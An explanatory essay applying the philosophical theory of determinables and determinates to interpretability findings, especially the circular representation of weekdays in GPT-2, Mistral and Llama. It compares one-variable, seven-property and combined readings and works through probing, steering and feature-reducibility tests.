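# Determinables and determinates as a model for neural network features

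## Background: features in networks and determinables in philosophy

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word in a text is. To do this, it turns every word into a long list of numbers, and many researchers are trying to find out what those numbers stand for. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, researchers found that the lists for the names of the seven days lie on a circle in calendar order. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count this circle among the counterexamples to the view that networks represent everything by directions.

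It is less clear whether the circle represents seven properties (being Monday, being Tuesday and so on) that happen to sit in a neat arrangement, or one variable, day of the week, with seven values. Both descriptions may be correct, at different levels of specificity. Philosophers have a worked-out account of how a property such as colour or mass relates to its specific values. They call colour a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates. The account has definite logical consequences, and one can ask whether a network's states conform to them. No published study seems to address the question in that form. The philosophers wrote about colours and shapes, and machine-learning researchers mostly don't use their vocabulary, so connections between the two literatures are usually inferences rather than reported results.

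### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input, or for one token of it, at a given layer. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a layer is one of the successive stages of the computation. An activation with *d* entries is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, so we can measure its distance from other activations and describe the directions in which it might move. The dot product of an activation with a fixed direction (of length one) is a number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Two non-parallel directions span a plane, the smallest subspace that can contain a circle.

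The best-known example of a meaningful direction comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. The vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the one from "man" to "woman", which suggests that one direction represents gender. Such arithmetic is less reliable than this example implies. Lee and colleagues cite the GloVe embeddings, which reportedly solved 75% of the analogies on one kind of test but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

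*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the general idea its usual form, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction W, and an activation in which several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The map from features to activation must be linear, but the features may depend on the text in complicated ways. One argument for the hypothesis is that a typical layer begins with a linear operation, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers some. The weekday circle counts against only the strong version, and Elhage and colleagues leave room to defend even that version, since whether a representation is linear depends on what one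 takes the features to be.

The choice of candidate feature can greatly affect how well a probe performs. A probe is a small model, often just a linear function, that researchers fit to activations to predict some property of the input. In a 2023 experiment described by Lee and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while linear probes for "my stone" and "your stone" on the same network reached 99% at the fourth layer.

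A successful probe shows that information can be read from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, in which they change an activation during a run and observe how the later states and the output change. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

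That feature came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for dealing with what Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions, at the cost of some interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The cost stays low if features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. In one demonstration a small network had to fit five artificial features into two dimensions. With features that were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. The pentagon is a useful warning about the weekday circle. Its corners are not values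 of any common variable, so a ring of points cannot by itself establish that there is one. (Nor does the pentagon explain why a ring of day names should follow the calendar.)

Researchers train an SAE, a second network, to undo the packing by rewriting activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and its own activity on each input. Huben and colleagues trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M and found interpretable latents, including one for words that begin with "w". Lee and colleagues observe that much of the work with SAEs, linear probes and steering vectors assumes that features are represented linearly. So when an SAE splits the weekdays into separate latents, the split may result as much from the SAE as from how the network represents weekdays.

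There is no settled definition of a feature, but Elhage and colleagues consider three. A feature might be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat", which seems wrong. It might be a property that people can understand, but a network could learn something about chemistry that people do not yet understand. The definition they tentatively use is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. None of these definitions settles whether the feature is "Monday" or "day of the week". Both are functions of the input that people can easily understand. The neuron definition perhaps favours "Monday", since a neuron's single number can more readily express whether something is present than which of seven options applies.

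The vehicle is the activation that represents something, and the content is what it represents. The circle formed by the activations for the days of the week is a property of the vehicles. The fact that no day is both Monday and Tuesday is about the days themselves, so it belongs to the content. Whether such facts about the content are reflected in the vehicles is an empirical question.

### Johnson's distinction

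The words "determinable" and "determinate" go back to the scholastics, but their modern use begins with the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, in *Logic, Part I* (1921). Johnson starts from the textbook rules for dividing a class into sub-classes. The sub-classes must exclude one another and together exhaust the class, and the division must have a single basis, such as colour or size. Textbooks usually didn't explain what sort of thing a basis is, and Johnson set out to explain it.

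Johnson compares "Red is a colour" with "Plato is a man". Both sentences seem to put an item into a class. Plato is in the class of men because he has a property, being human, that all its members share. In Johnson's view, red, green and yellow share no such property that makes each of them a colour. They belong together because of the special way in which they differ. Red and circular are merely distinct, whereas red and blue are opposed, since a surface can't be both all over. Colour and shape are therefore determinables, and red and circular are their respective determinates. Arthur Prior, writing in 1949, thought that Johnson had denied too much, since red and blue do have in common that each characterises a thing in respect of its colour. The disagreement has a rough counterpart in activation space, where one could look for a component that all seven weekdays share, in addition to the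 differences between them.

Johnson also remarks that a determinable "generates" its determinates. Anyone who understands what it is for a whole number to be "less than 4" already has the notion of 3, 2 and 1, but someone can understand "the apostles of Jesus" without having any notion of Peter or John. "Day of the week" seems more like the number example, because a person who could not list the days would hardly count as having the concept.

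### Why determination is neither conjunction nor disjunction

Johnson's relation is of interest only if it differs from the other ways one property can be more specific than another, such as conjunction. John Searle (1967), in *Determinables and Determinates*, offers a simple test for telling the two apart. "All humans are animals which are …" is traditionally completed with "rational", and being rational is logically independent of being an animal. "All red things are coloured things which are …" has no such completion, because any word that fits the gap has to mean red, so being red is not a conjunction of being coloured and some independent property.

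Weekdays pass this test with a small reservation. Monday can be defined as the day of the week after Sunday, but this definition relies on another determinate of the same determinable, so it adds no independent condition. Shapes are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* points out that Johnson counts circular as a determinate of shape, even though geometry can define a circle by adding conditions to a more general notion. The absence of a conjunctive definition is therefore a good sign of determination for colour, but a less good one elsewhere.

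Johnson also redescribes ordinary conjunction in terms of determinables. On his account, a botanist classifying a plant fills in places that were open from the start, rather than adding one trait to another. He writes determinables in capitals and determinates in small letters, so that PQRST is a plant with some number of seed leaves, some arrangement of stamens and so on, pQRST is a plant with the number of seed leaves filled in, and pqRST has the stamens filled in as well. The number of letters never changes. One can picture the activation for a token in the same way, with places for its language, its part of speech and, where it has one, its day of the week. This differs from the linear sum of features, in which an activation may contain or lack a feature, because in Johnson's scheme the place is given and only its value varies.

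Disjunction also fails to capture the relation between determinables and determinates, but for different reasons. Red-or-round is not a determinable, even though everything red is red or round and "red" is the more specific of the two. A ball can be both red and round, and the two properties are not particularly similar, whereas red and blue are incompatible and alike in being colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* uses this example to distinguish the two relations. It also notes that some philosophers identify colour with the disjunction of all its determinates. They still need to explain why these disjuncts exclude and resemble one another, since disjuncts in general need not do either.

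### The principles

To have a determinate property is to have its determinable in a specific way. For example, being red is one way of being coloured. This is the principle of increased specificity. The relation can apply repeatedly, so determinates come in levels. Red and blue are on one level, and scarlet and navy are on a finer one. Red is therefore both a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet.

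Levels are easier to recognise than to define. In 1959 Searle proposed that two determinates of the same determinable are on the same level if neither implies the other. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this would put red and buttercup on the same level, although buttercup is a shade of yellow and belongs with scarlet. It would also put "weekend" and "Tuesday" on the same level, although "Tuesday" is more specific. An example from Johnson illustrates the difference between levels better. If two collections each have twelve members, they share every numerical property, such as being divisible by 4. If we know only that each has more than seven members, they may differ in other numerical properties, as the twelve apostles and the nine muses do. Similarly, knowing that today is Saturday is enough to work out what day tomorrow is, but knowing only that it is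 the weekend is not.

Inheritance, requisite determination and exclusion are simple to state formally. Let D be a determinable, d₁ to dₙ all its determinates at one level, and x any single thing that might have these properties.

- Inheritance: if x has any dᵢ, then x has D. Whatever is scarlet is red.
- Requisite determination: if x has D, then x has d₁ or d₂ or … or dₙ. Whatever is red is scarlet, or crimson, or some other shade of red.
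- Exclusion: x never has both dᵢ and dⱼ, where these are different determinates. No surface is red and blue all over at one time.

Whether exclusion is violated depends on what x is. A flag can be red and blue, but Johnson says the two colours belong to different parts, each of which is a thing in its own right. The same applies to text. "The shop is shut on Monday and Tuesday" doesn't violate exclusion, because it mentions two days and each of them is only one day. So before we can say that an activation with traces of both names violates exclusion, we have to know whether it represents one day or two.

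The remaining principle is comparability. Determinates of the same determinable can be ranked by similarity. Red is nearer to orange than to yellow, but it makes little sense to ask whether red is nearer to square or to loud, which fall under other determinables. For many determinables, these comparisons order the determinates, with some lying between others. Johnson distinguishes several kinds of order. In a discrete order each determinate has a next one, while in a continuous order there is always another between any two. Either kind may continue without end or return to its start. A determinable has more than one determination dimension if its determinates differ in several respects at once. Colours, for example, differ in hue, brightness and saturation, which vary more or less independently, although Johnson thought none of them occurs without the others.

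On this classification, the days of the week are a discrete cyclic series. Monday is one step from Tuesday and Sunday, and three steps from Thursday and Friday, counting the shorter way round. Betweenness is ambiguous on a cycle, since one can go from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday or through Sunday, but the days can still be ranked by distance. A circle in activation space would reproduce that ranking, but it would also contain points between Monday and Tuesday that correspond to no day.

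Philosophers drew these principles from a few favourite examples, especially colour, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that some may hold for most determinables but not all. Comparability, exclusion and requisite determination all have critics. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry even calls colour, the standard example, anomalous among qualities. A network that broke one of the principles might therefore still represent a determinable, though one that fits the principles less neatly than colour does.

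### What "not Monday" implies

Suppose that a meeting will take place on a certain day, and that the day is not Monday. It follows that the day is Tuesday, Wednesday, or one of the other four. Besides the denial that it is Monday, this inference needs the premise that the thing in question has a day-of-the-week value at all. Requisite determination then implies that it has one of the seven values, the denial rules out Monday, and exclusion ensures that exactly one of the other six is correct.

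"The price is not Monday" does not imply that the price is some other day, because requisite determination applies only to things that have the determinable, and a price is not a day. Searle thinks that something is already wrong with the sentence. On his account, neither a determinate term nor its negation is true of a thing unless the highest determinable above that term is also true of it, which is why "The number seventeen is not red" sounds as odd as "The number seventeen is red". Philosophers disagree about what makes such sentences odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* includes among the candidates that they have content but no truth value, and that they suffer from a failed presupposition. One might also call the sentence about the price true, since no price is a day. The inference to another day fails on all of these views.

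Ordinary English uses "not" for two kinds of negation. "Not blue" can mean having a colour other than blue, or it can mean only that something isn't blue, which may also be true of things with no colour. A note in *More on negation*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, uses the made-up word "eulb" for the complement of blue within colour, so that blue and eulb together exhaust the determinable. A red apple is eulb. The number seventeen is not blue, if one allows that sentence at all, but it is not eulb either, because it has no colour. In Johnson's similar example from botany, if a class of plants has no corolla, the question of whether its corolla is regular or irregular does not arise, and "not regular" does not imply "irregular".

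According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Johnson set out four principles for determinables to match four laws of logic. These laws include non-contradiction (nothing is both P and not-P) and excluded middle (everything is either P or not-P). Exclusion is the natural counterpart of the first, and requisite determination of the second. Requisite determination is more informative than excluded middle because it replaces the bare "not-P" with a list of positive alternatives, but it applies only to things that have the determinable.

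The same structure can be used to examine a network. Seven independent on/off features, one for each day of the week, would have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns. Exclusion removes every pattern with two or more features on, which leaves eight, one for each day and one with every feature off. Requisite determination reserves the all-off pattern for things with no day of the week, such as prices. The linear sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … does not impose these limits, because its coefficients can take any values. If a network's activations respect the limits when they represent a single day, the network must have learned to do this or must use a code of another form. The input "not Monday", said of a day, fits none of the eight patterns, because it implies that there is a day but leaves six candidates. A network that represents it correctly therefore needs another state, which represents that there is a day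 without picking one out.

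## Three readings of a circular code and what each predicts

Every entry of an activation vector has an exact value, even if the vector represents a day without specifying which one. In the same way, the printed words "some day" have an exact shape although they pick out no particular day. Something similar happens in human imagination. Someone who imagines a speckled hen need not imagine any particular number of speckles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as a possible exception to requisite determination. The exception would apply only to the hen as imagined, since a real hen has a definite number of speckles and the imaginer's brain is presumably in a definite state too.

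A test of the principles therefore has to compare activations for different inputs, rather than search activations for missing or doubled values. It also needs some assumption about how differences between activations relate to differences between days.

### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" both for vehicles (the things in a network that represent) and for contents (what those things represent), often in the same paper. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post that applies the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, gives examples. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly use "feature" for parts of the network connected by weights, but sometimes for things in a picture, such as a dog's head. Elhage and colleagues mostly use it for what the network represents, such as the colour red, but sometimes for a direction in activation space.

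Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend asking separately which contents a network represents and which of its parts are the vehicles that carry them. In the weekday case, the first question is whether an activation stands for the day, for the word "Monday", or perhaps only for a capitalised noun of time. The second is whether the vehicles are seven directions, an angle in a plane, or something else. Asking whether the network has one variable or seven properties mixes these questions, because a network could have seven separate vehicles whose contents are all values of one determinable.

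Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, "one variable" and "seven properties" could both be useful descriptions of the same network. But unless the two descriptions differ in some prediction, they differ only in wording.

### When a layout carries content

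The seven points lie in calendar order, but their order may not represent the order of the days. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, explain why with thermometers. On their account, a representational system has vehicles, contents, and an interpretation function that maps each vehicle to its content. In a mercury thermometer with 100 possible heights, the mapping follows a single rule, that taller columns stand for warmer temperatures. Now suppose someone assigns temperatures to the heights one by one, at random, and by luck each height gets the same temperature as before. The pairs are the same, but only the ordinary thermometer is analog, because a relation between its heights stands for a relation between temperatures, whereas the randomly assigned heights work like names.

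The weekday circle could resemble either thermometer. Neighbouring positions may stand for neighbouring days, or each position may be just a name and the calendar order may have some other cause. A plot of the activations would look the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Lee, Myers and Rabin leave open what a rule of interpretation consists in, and nobody stipulates one for a trained network. The natural test is whether later layers use the distances between the points.

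An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that preserves certain relations, so the term is also indefinite until someone states which relations. The circle preserves "is the day after" but not alphabetical order, in which Monday comes right after Friday. Relations are also easy to invent. In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley pairs 0 °C with 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm, then defines a relation that puts the three heights in that order, just so that the mapping preserves it. Maley therefore requires a natural relation, meaning the order that magnitudes already have. For activations, ordinary distance is a reasonable candidate. It wasn't defined to fit the days of the week, and it matters to the next layer because a linear operation sends activations that are close enough together to results that are close together.

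Days of the week don't fit Maley's definition well in another respect. The definition concerns magnitudes, which increase and decrease, but Tuesday is not more of anything than Monday, and the series starts again after Sunday. Lee, Myers and Rabin are more permissive. They count a photograph, which represents hues by hues, as analog, even though hue is not a magnitude either, since no hue is greater than another. Their account can therefore also count a circle that represents a cycle as analog.

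An exact correspondence is perhaps too much to expect of a trained network. Lee, Myers and Rabin measure correspondence as a matter of degree. They remove as few elements as possible until the rest correspond exactly, then divide the number left by the original number. Suppose a network placed the days of the week around a circle in the right order, except that Tuesday and Wednesday were swapped. Removing either one would restore the cyclic order, so the score would be 6/7, or about 0.86. A code without any rule about relations scores 0, even if it looks orderly.

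### Two models of a determinable

Comparing structure with structure also requires an exact description of the content. Denby offers one in *Determinable nominalism* (2001), which treats a determinable together with all its determinates as the unit of analysis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the definition, a determinable is a pair ⟨S, f⟩, where S is a metric space (a set of points with a distance between any two of them) and f is a function that assigns a set of things to each point. A determinate is the determinable together with the set assigned to one point.

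For weekdays, S has seven points, numbered 0 to 6. The distance between points i and j is the smaller of |i − j| and 7 − |i − j|, and f assigns each calendar date to its point. Most of the principles then follow. Exclusion holds because a function has only one value for each thing. Inheritance holds because everything at Monday's point is in the domain of f, and requisite determination holds because everything in the domain has a point. A price is outside the domain, so it has no weekday. Weekdays are comparable because there are distances between their points. The model cannot define Monday independently of its determinable, because the definition of a determinate refers to the determinable.

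Funkhouser (2006), in *The Determinable-Determinate Relation*, starts from the determination dimensions and uses them as the axes of a property space. The whole space corresponds to the determinable, and each point to a determinate that is as specific as possible. Regions correspond to everything in between, such as red. A property B is a determinate of a property A if and only if:

1. A and B have the same determination dimensions;
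2. B has all the features that A does not allow to vary;
3. the property space of B is a proper subset of the property space of A.

Three-sidedness is a feature that doesn't vary, since triangles can differ in their angles but not in their number of sides. Falling on a Saturday is a determinate of falling on a weekend, because {Saturday} is a proper subset of {Saturday, Sunday}. Falling on a rainy Saturday is not a determinate of falling on a weekend, because it adds a new dimension, weather. The model therefore separates determination from conjunction. It also handles levels more directly than Denby's definition, which attaches determinates to single points and would need an addition to cover "weekend".

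Funkhouser's method for finding the dimensions is broadly empirical and consists of asking how the determinates of X can differ with regard to being X. The phrase "with regard to being X" matters for activations too, since the activations for "Monday" in two different sentences will differ in many entries but still represent the same day.

Both models assume that determinates can be placed at distances from one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is always possible. For example, it is unclear whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or a hexagon, or whether pine smells more like roses or violets. Distances between weekdays are easier to judge. Philosophers have also used both models in the dispute over whether a determinable is anything beyond its determinates, but the models' structure doesn't seem to depend on who is right.

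The interpretability paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that looks much like Denby's. It defines a feature as a function from a subset of the inputs into a space of one or more dimensions, and calls the feature active on that subset. One example maps each whole-number token to its value and is inactive on all other tokens. Being active corresponds to having the determinable, and the vector corresponds to having a particular determinate.

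The resemblance has limits. Denby's f maps things, such as dates, to points, and the distances between points measure how similar the determinates are. The function of Engels and colleagues maps inputs to vectors, and the distances between vectors need not represent anything. It also returns exactly one vector for each input, but this doesn't guarantee exclusion, because a single vector may represent two days. Their definition allows either one two-dimensional feature that is active on all the day names or seven one-dimensional features that are each active on one of them. Engels and colleagues add tests for whether a feature breaks up into simpler ones. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog does break up under these tests, although breed seems as good a candidate for a determinable as day of the week.

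### One variable, seven properties, or both

Let v₁ to v₇ be the average activations for the seven days. On the one-variable reading, the network represents the days as seven values of a single variable, and each day's position on the circle is its value. Later layers use the arrangement of these positions, as we use the heights in a thermometer. On the seven-property reading, each vᵢ represents one day, and later layers respond to each one separately. The circle is then a property of the activations that doesn't represent anything about the days, like the pentagon in which Elhage and colleagues' small network arranged five unrelated features.

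The combined reading splits each vector vᵢ into the mean of all seven vectors, m = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₇)/7, and its deviation from that mean, uᵢ = vᵢ − m. On this reading, m represents that something is a day and uᵢ represents which day it is, so the network would represent both the determinable and the determinate. The mean would then be a shared component of the kind that Prior's view suggests.

The equation vᵢ = m + uᵢ holds for any seven vectors, so it is not evidence for the combined reading. Even seven mutually perpendicular unit vectors have a mean of length 1/√7, or about 0.38. The combined reading is a substantive claim only if it also predicts that m is present for every day and absent for words that aren't days, and that later layers respond to it.

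A code of this kind would be a hybrid in the sense of Lee, Myers and Rabin, whose example is a thermometer with a coloured column. The column's height represents temperature analogically, and its colour represents cloud cover by stipulation. In the code, m would be a plain mark and the deviations would have an analog structure. Lee, Myers and Rabin assume for simplicity that the parts of a system combine freely, so that any height can occur with any colour, but the parts of a code for a determinable should not combine freely. The mark m can sensibly occur without a deviation, as a representation of some day or other. A deviation should not occur without m, because it would represent something as Tuesday but not as a day, and nothing can be Tuesday without being a day.

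This is a rough counterpart in activations to Searle's contrast between determination and conjunction. If "human" means "rational animal", a network could use its component for "rational" elsewhere, say for angels. But it should not use its component for "Tuesday" without the one for "day". This prediction covers only the combinations the network produces on its own. An experimenter could still subtract m and leave the deviation in place.

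### Combinations and distances

Seven on/off properties allow 128 patterns, but a network that represents one day at a time needs only eight of them. Specifying one of eight patterns takes three bits rather than seven, so a code with room for all 128 would be wasteful.

In the circular code, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one centred at zero. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, and days k steps apart lie at a distance of 2 sin(k × 180°/7). The alternative gives each day its own vector of length one at right angles to all the others. The table also lists the dot product of each day's vector with Monday's, which is what a linear layer computes when it uses Monday's direction to detect Monday.

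| Day | Steps from Monday | Distance on the circle | Dot product on the circle | Distance, perpendicular vectors | Dot product, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 2 | 1.56 | −0.22 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Thursday, Friday | 3 | 1.95 | −0.90 | 1.41 | 0 |

With perpendicular vectors, every day is equally far from every other, so the distances don't reflect the order of the week. On the circle, the dot product with Monday's vector is highest for Monday and falls off on either side. Maley describes a similar pattern in cells of the visual system, which fire fastest at one orientation of a stimulus and more slowly as the stimulus turns away from it in either direction. A set of such cells can represent a single variable, orientation. A network with seven detectors, one for each day, may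 likewise represent a single variable, particularly if each detector also responds weakly to the neighbouring days.

Seven independent properties would interfere with one another if their vectors all lay in the plane of the circle. The vectors for Sunday and Tuesday add up to 1.25 times the vector for Monday, so a layer that detects Monday would respond more strongly to those two together than to Monday itself. All seven vectors add up to zero, which is the same as having none of them. The other 126 combinations all have different sums, but many of these lie close together. If the vectors were perpendicular, a linear layer could read off each property without interference from the rest. A circle is therefore a sensible arrangement only if the days rarely occur together in one activation. This holds on either reading, because seven separate properties that never occur together could also share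 a plane.

### What the principles predict

The later layers receive only the activation, so no experiment can distinguish two readings that agree on every vector and on how the later layers respond to it. The one-variable and seven-property readings can therefore differ in only two ways. First, the day vectors may have components outside the plane of the circle, which could keep the days separate under the seven-property reading. Second, the later layers may respond differently to points in the plane other than the seven day points, depending on which reading is correct. The predictions below are inferences from the models, not published results.

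Comparability predicts that distances between activations follow distances in the calendar, which is true of the circle but not of the perpendicular code. The distances alone don't refute the seven-property reading, because it was framed to allow for a circle. But anyone who holds that reading still has to explain why separate signs should fall into calendar order. One possible explanation is that neighbouring days occur in similar texts.

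A better test is whether the network uses the arrangement. Suppose a later layer has to map each day to the next. On the circle, a rotation of 51.4 degrees does this for all seven days. A linear map of a plane is determined by what it does to two vectors in different directions, so a layer that has learned to take Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday would also get the other five right. If the days were perpendicular vectors, those two examples would not determine what the layer does to Thursday. The one-variable reading predicts that operations learned on some days carry over to the rest, and the seven-property reading gives no reason to expect this.

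Structure also reduces the errors that noise causes. Lee, Myers and Rabin imagine a map that assigns population densities to infinitely many shades of red at random. A reader who misjudged a shade slightly could be very wrong about the density, whereas on an orderly map the error would be small. Similarly, noise on the circle should cause confusion mainly between neighbouring days, while the perpendicular code predicts no such pattern. This difference again distinguishes the circle from the perpendicular code, but it doesn't show what the circle represents.

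Exclusion predicts that an activation for a single day never represents two. Ordinary inputs hardly separate the readings on this point, because no date is both Monday and Tuesday, so seven separate properties would not occur together even if the network had learned no constraint against it. Steering can create the missing case by adding the vectors for Sunday and Tuesday to an activation that represents no day. If the later layers respond mainly to the plane, they should behave as if the day were Monday, as the one-variable reading predicts. If they use parts of the vectors outside the plane, they may respond to Sunday and Tuesday but not to Monday, as the seven-property reading predicts. Neighbouring days would make a poorer test, because their sum falls between them and resembles both.

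A sentence that mentions two days, such as "Open on Monday and closed on Wednesday", involves two variables with one value each. A network could keep the variables apart by giving each its own plane, and exclusion would then hold within each plane.

Determinates also come in levels, so the network should be able to represent groups of days such as the weekend. Saturday and Sunday each have a dot product of 0.90 with the direction midway between them, Friday and Monday have 0.22, and the other days have negative values. A linear probe can therefore separate the weekend from the other days with a single threshold. Within the plane, it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday, since no straight line divides those three points from the other four. A line can separate only 44 of the 128 possible groups (counting the empty group and the full one), those whose members are next to one another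 on the circle. If the seven days had perpendicular vectors, a probe could separate all 128. If a probe on the whole activation easily picks out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the network also encodes the days in directions outside the plane. That would leave the seven-property reading open, although it wouldn't show that the network uses the information.

Inheritance predicts that whatever represents Monday also represents a day, and here the combined reading differs from the others. If the circle is centred on zero and words that aren't days also lie at zero, no linear probe can separate the two groups, because the days surround the other words. A probe that measures distance from the centre could. On the combined reading, a linear probe along m works if m points out of the plane, and it gives all seven days the same score. With perpendicular vectors, a linear probe also works, but it amounts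 to a disjunction, "Monday or Tuesday or …". Training the probe on six days and a range of other words, then testing it on the seventh day, can reveal this. On the combined reading, the seventh day should score like the other six. If the vectors are perpendicular, it should score no higher than a word that isn't a day. The comparison words should include "January" and "yesterday", because otherwise the probe may learn to recognise words for times.

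Requisite determination applies to days themselves, so it doesn't rule out representing a day without specifying which one. The phrase "one day next week" seems to require such a representation. On a circle centred on zero, the only position equally close to all seven days is the centre, where things with no day already are. A network that used only the circle would therefore represent an unspecified day and a price identically in this variable. On the combined reading they differ, because an unspecified day has m and a price doesn't. With perpendicular vectors, the network might switch on all seven slightly, which would give a vector of length 0.38 if each had a strength of one seventh, or it might switch on none. Comparing "one day next week" with a price is therefore most useful for deciding between the simplest form of the one-variable reading and the combined reading.

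### Discrete or continuous is a different question

Funkhouser allows determination dimensions to have either discrete or continuous values, so seven separate clusters of activations need not count in favour of seven properties over one variable. The days of the week can be described by one variable of either kind. If the dimension is the place of a day in the week, it has seven values, and Tuesday is a point with no determinates of its own. If the dimension is the time since the week began, Tuesday is a region, and Tuesday morning is a determinate of Tuesday.

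Examples from the literature on analog representation support this point, showing that continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a layout to carry content. Maley describes a watch that is analog even though its second hand moves in steps. Lee, Myers and Rabin compare heat maps with 10 and 1,000 colours and find that the structure of each corresponds perfectly to the structure of what it represents, although the 1,000-colour map has more structure. Their map with infinitely many randomly assigned shades isn't analog.

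The two papers disagree about what a stepped code represents. Lee, Myers and Rabin build their measure on isomorphism, which requires as many vehicles as contents. Maley objects that a watch represents time, which is continuous or nearly so, rather than a quantity that comes in whole seconds. Maley therefore allows many moments to map to one position of the hand, and defines the watch's resolution as the smallest difference it can represent. On this view, seven positions on a circle could represent time within the week at a resolution of one day. They could equally well represent a discrete series. The positions would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which one the code represents.

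Seven properties can also come in degrees, because the strengths in the linear sum of features need not be zero or one. An activation may be part Monday and part Tuesday. A point halfway between the two days on the circle therefore has three possible interpretations. If the network represents continuous time and Monday's position stands for noon on Monday, the point stands for midnight between the two days. If the network represents a discrete variable, the point doesn't stand for any day. If it represents seven properties that come in degrees, the point stands for a mixture, perhaps because the input contains evidence for both days.

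## The weekday circle in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

Engels and colleagues made the weekday circle a standard example. They found it while looking for features that need more than one dimension, then tested whether models use it. When they moved activations from one day's position to another's while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the models' answers shifted to match. A 2026 study of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B found that the model answers such questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps of the computation, but only the second is direct evidence about whether the network calculates with the arrangement of the days.

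### Separable features and mixtures

Without Engels and colleagues' tests for whether a feature breaks up, two unrelated features written side by side would count as one two-dimensional feature. In these tests one may rotate the space, shift its origin, and then divide the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and division meets either of these conditions:

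- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- Mixture: the inputs fall into two kinds. For a share w of them, b is always zero and only a varies. For the rest, b is not zero.

If no choice meets either condition, the feature is irreducible. The paper's example of a separable pair is latitude and longitude. Its example of a mixture is a one-hot code for dog breeds, in which the coordinate for a dog's own breed is one and all the others are zero.

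Real activations are too noisy to meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how many bits knowing a reveals about b, and it is zero if the two are independent. The mixture index measures how often the feature can be close to zero along some direction while it is active:

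M = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

In this formula, f is the feature's vector for a random input, v is a direction, c is a shift, E is the average over inputs, and ε is 0.1. For a two-dimensional feature, v and c define a straight line, and M is the largest share of inputs that lie in a band around any such line. The band extends a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from the line on each side. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

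### The mixture test on two ideal codes

Suppose first that the seven days have perpendicular vectors of length one and are equally frequent. Take v to be Monday's vector and c to be zero. Monday's reading is then 1 and the other six readings are 0. The root-mean-square reading is √(1/7), or about 0.38, so the band extends 0.038 to either side of zero and contains six of the seven days. No band can contain all seven, because all the readings would then be smaller than a tenth of their own root-mean-square, which is impossible. The mixture index is therefore 6/7, or about 0.86, and the code counts as a mixture. It can be split into seven one-dimensional features, one for each day.

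If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, a straight line passes through at most two of them. The band around the line also contains at most two, because with ε at 0.1 any band that touches the circle is at most about 0.27 wide, while a strip must be at least 0.38 wide to contain three of the points. The mixture index is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29.

Separability does not distinguish these weekday codes, at least in the ideal case without noise, so only the mixture test can. If a and b are independent, every value of a must occur with every value of b, so the number of points is the number of a-values times the number of b-values. Seven is prime, so a code that gives the seven days distinct points can be separable only if a or b is constant, whatever the code's shape. Twelve months could be separable without this restriction if a network placed them on a grid of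 four seasons by three months.

The perpendicular code fails that test because no date is both Monday and Tuesday, so each day's coordinate is zero whenever another day's is not. This exclusion is a mark of determinates of one determinable, but when the code is one-hot, Engels and colleagues' definition treats it as a reason to count seven features. The definition also classifies the code for dog breeds as a mixture regardless of how later layers use it. They might respond to the presence of a breed, compare breeds, or treat them all as possible answers to one question.

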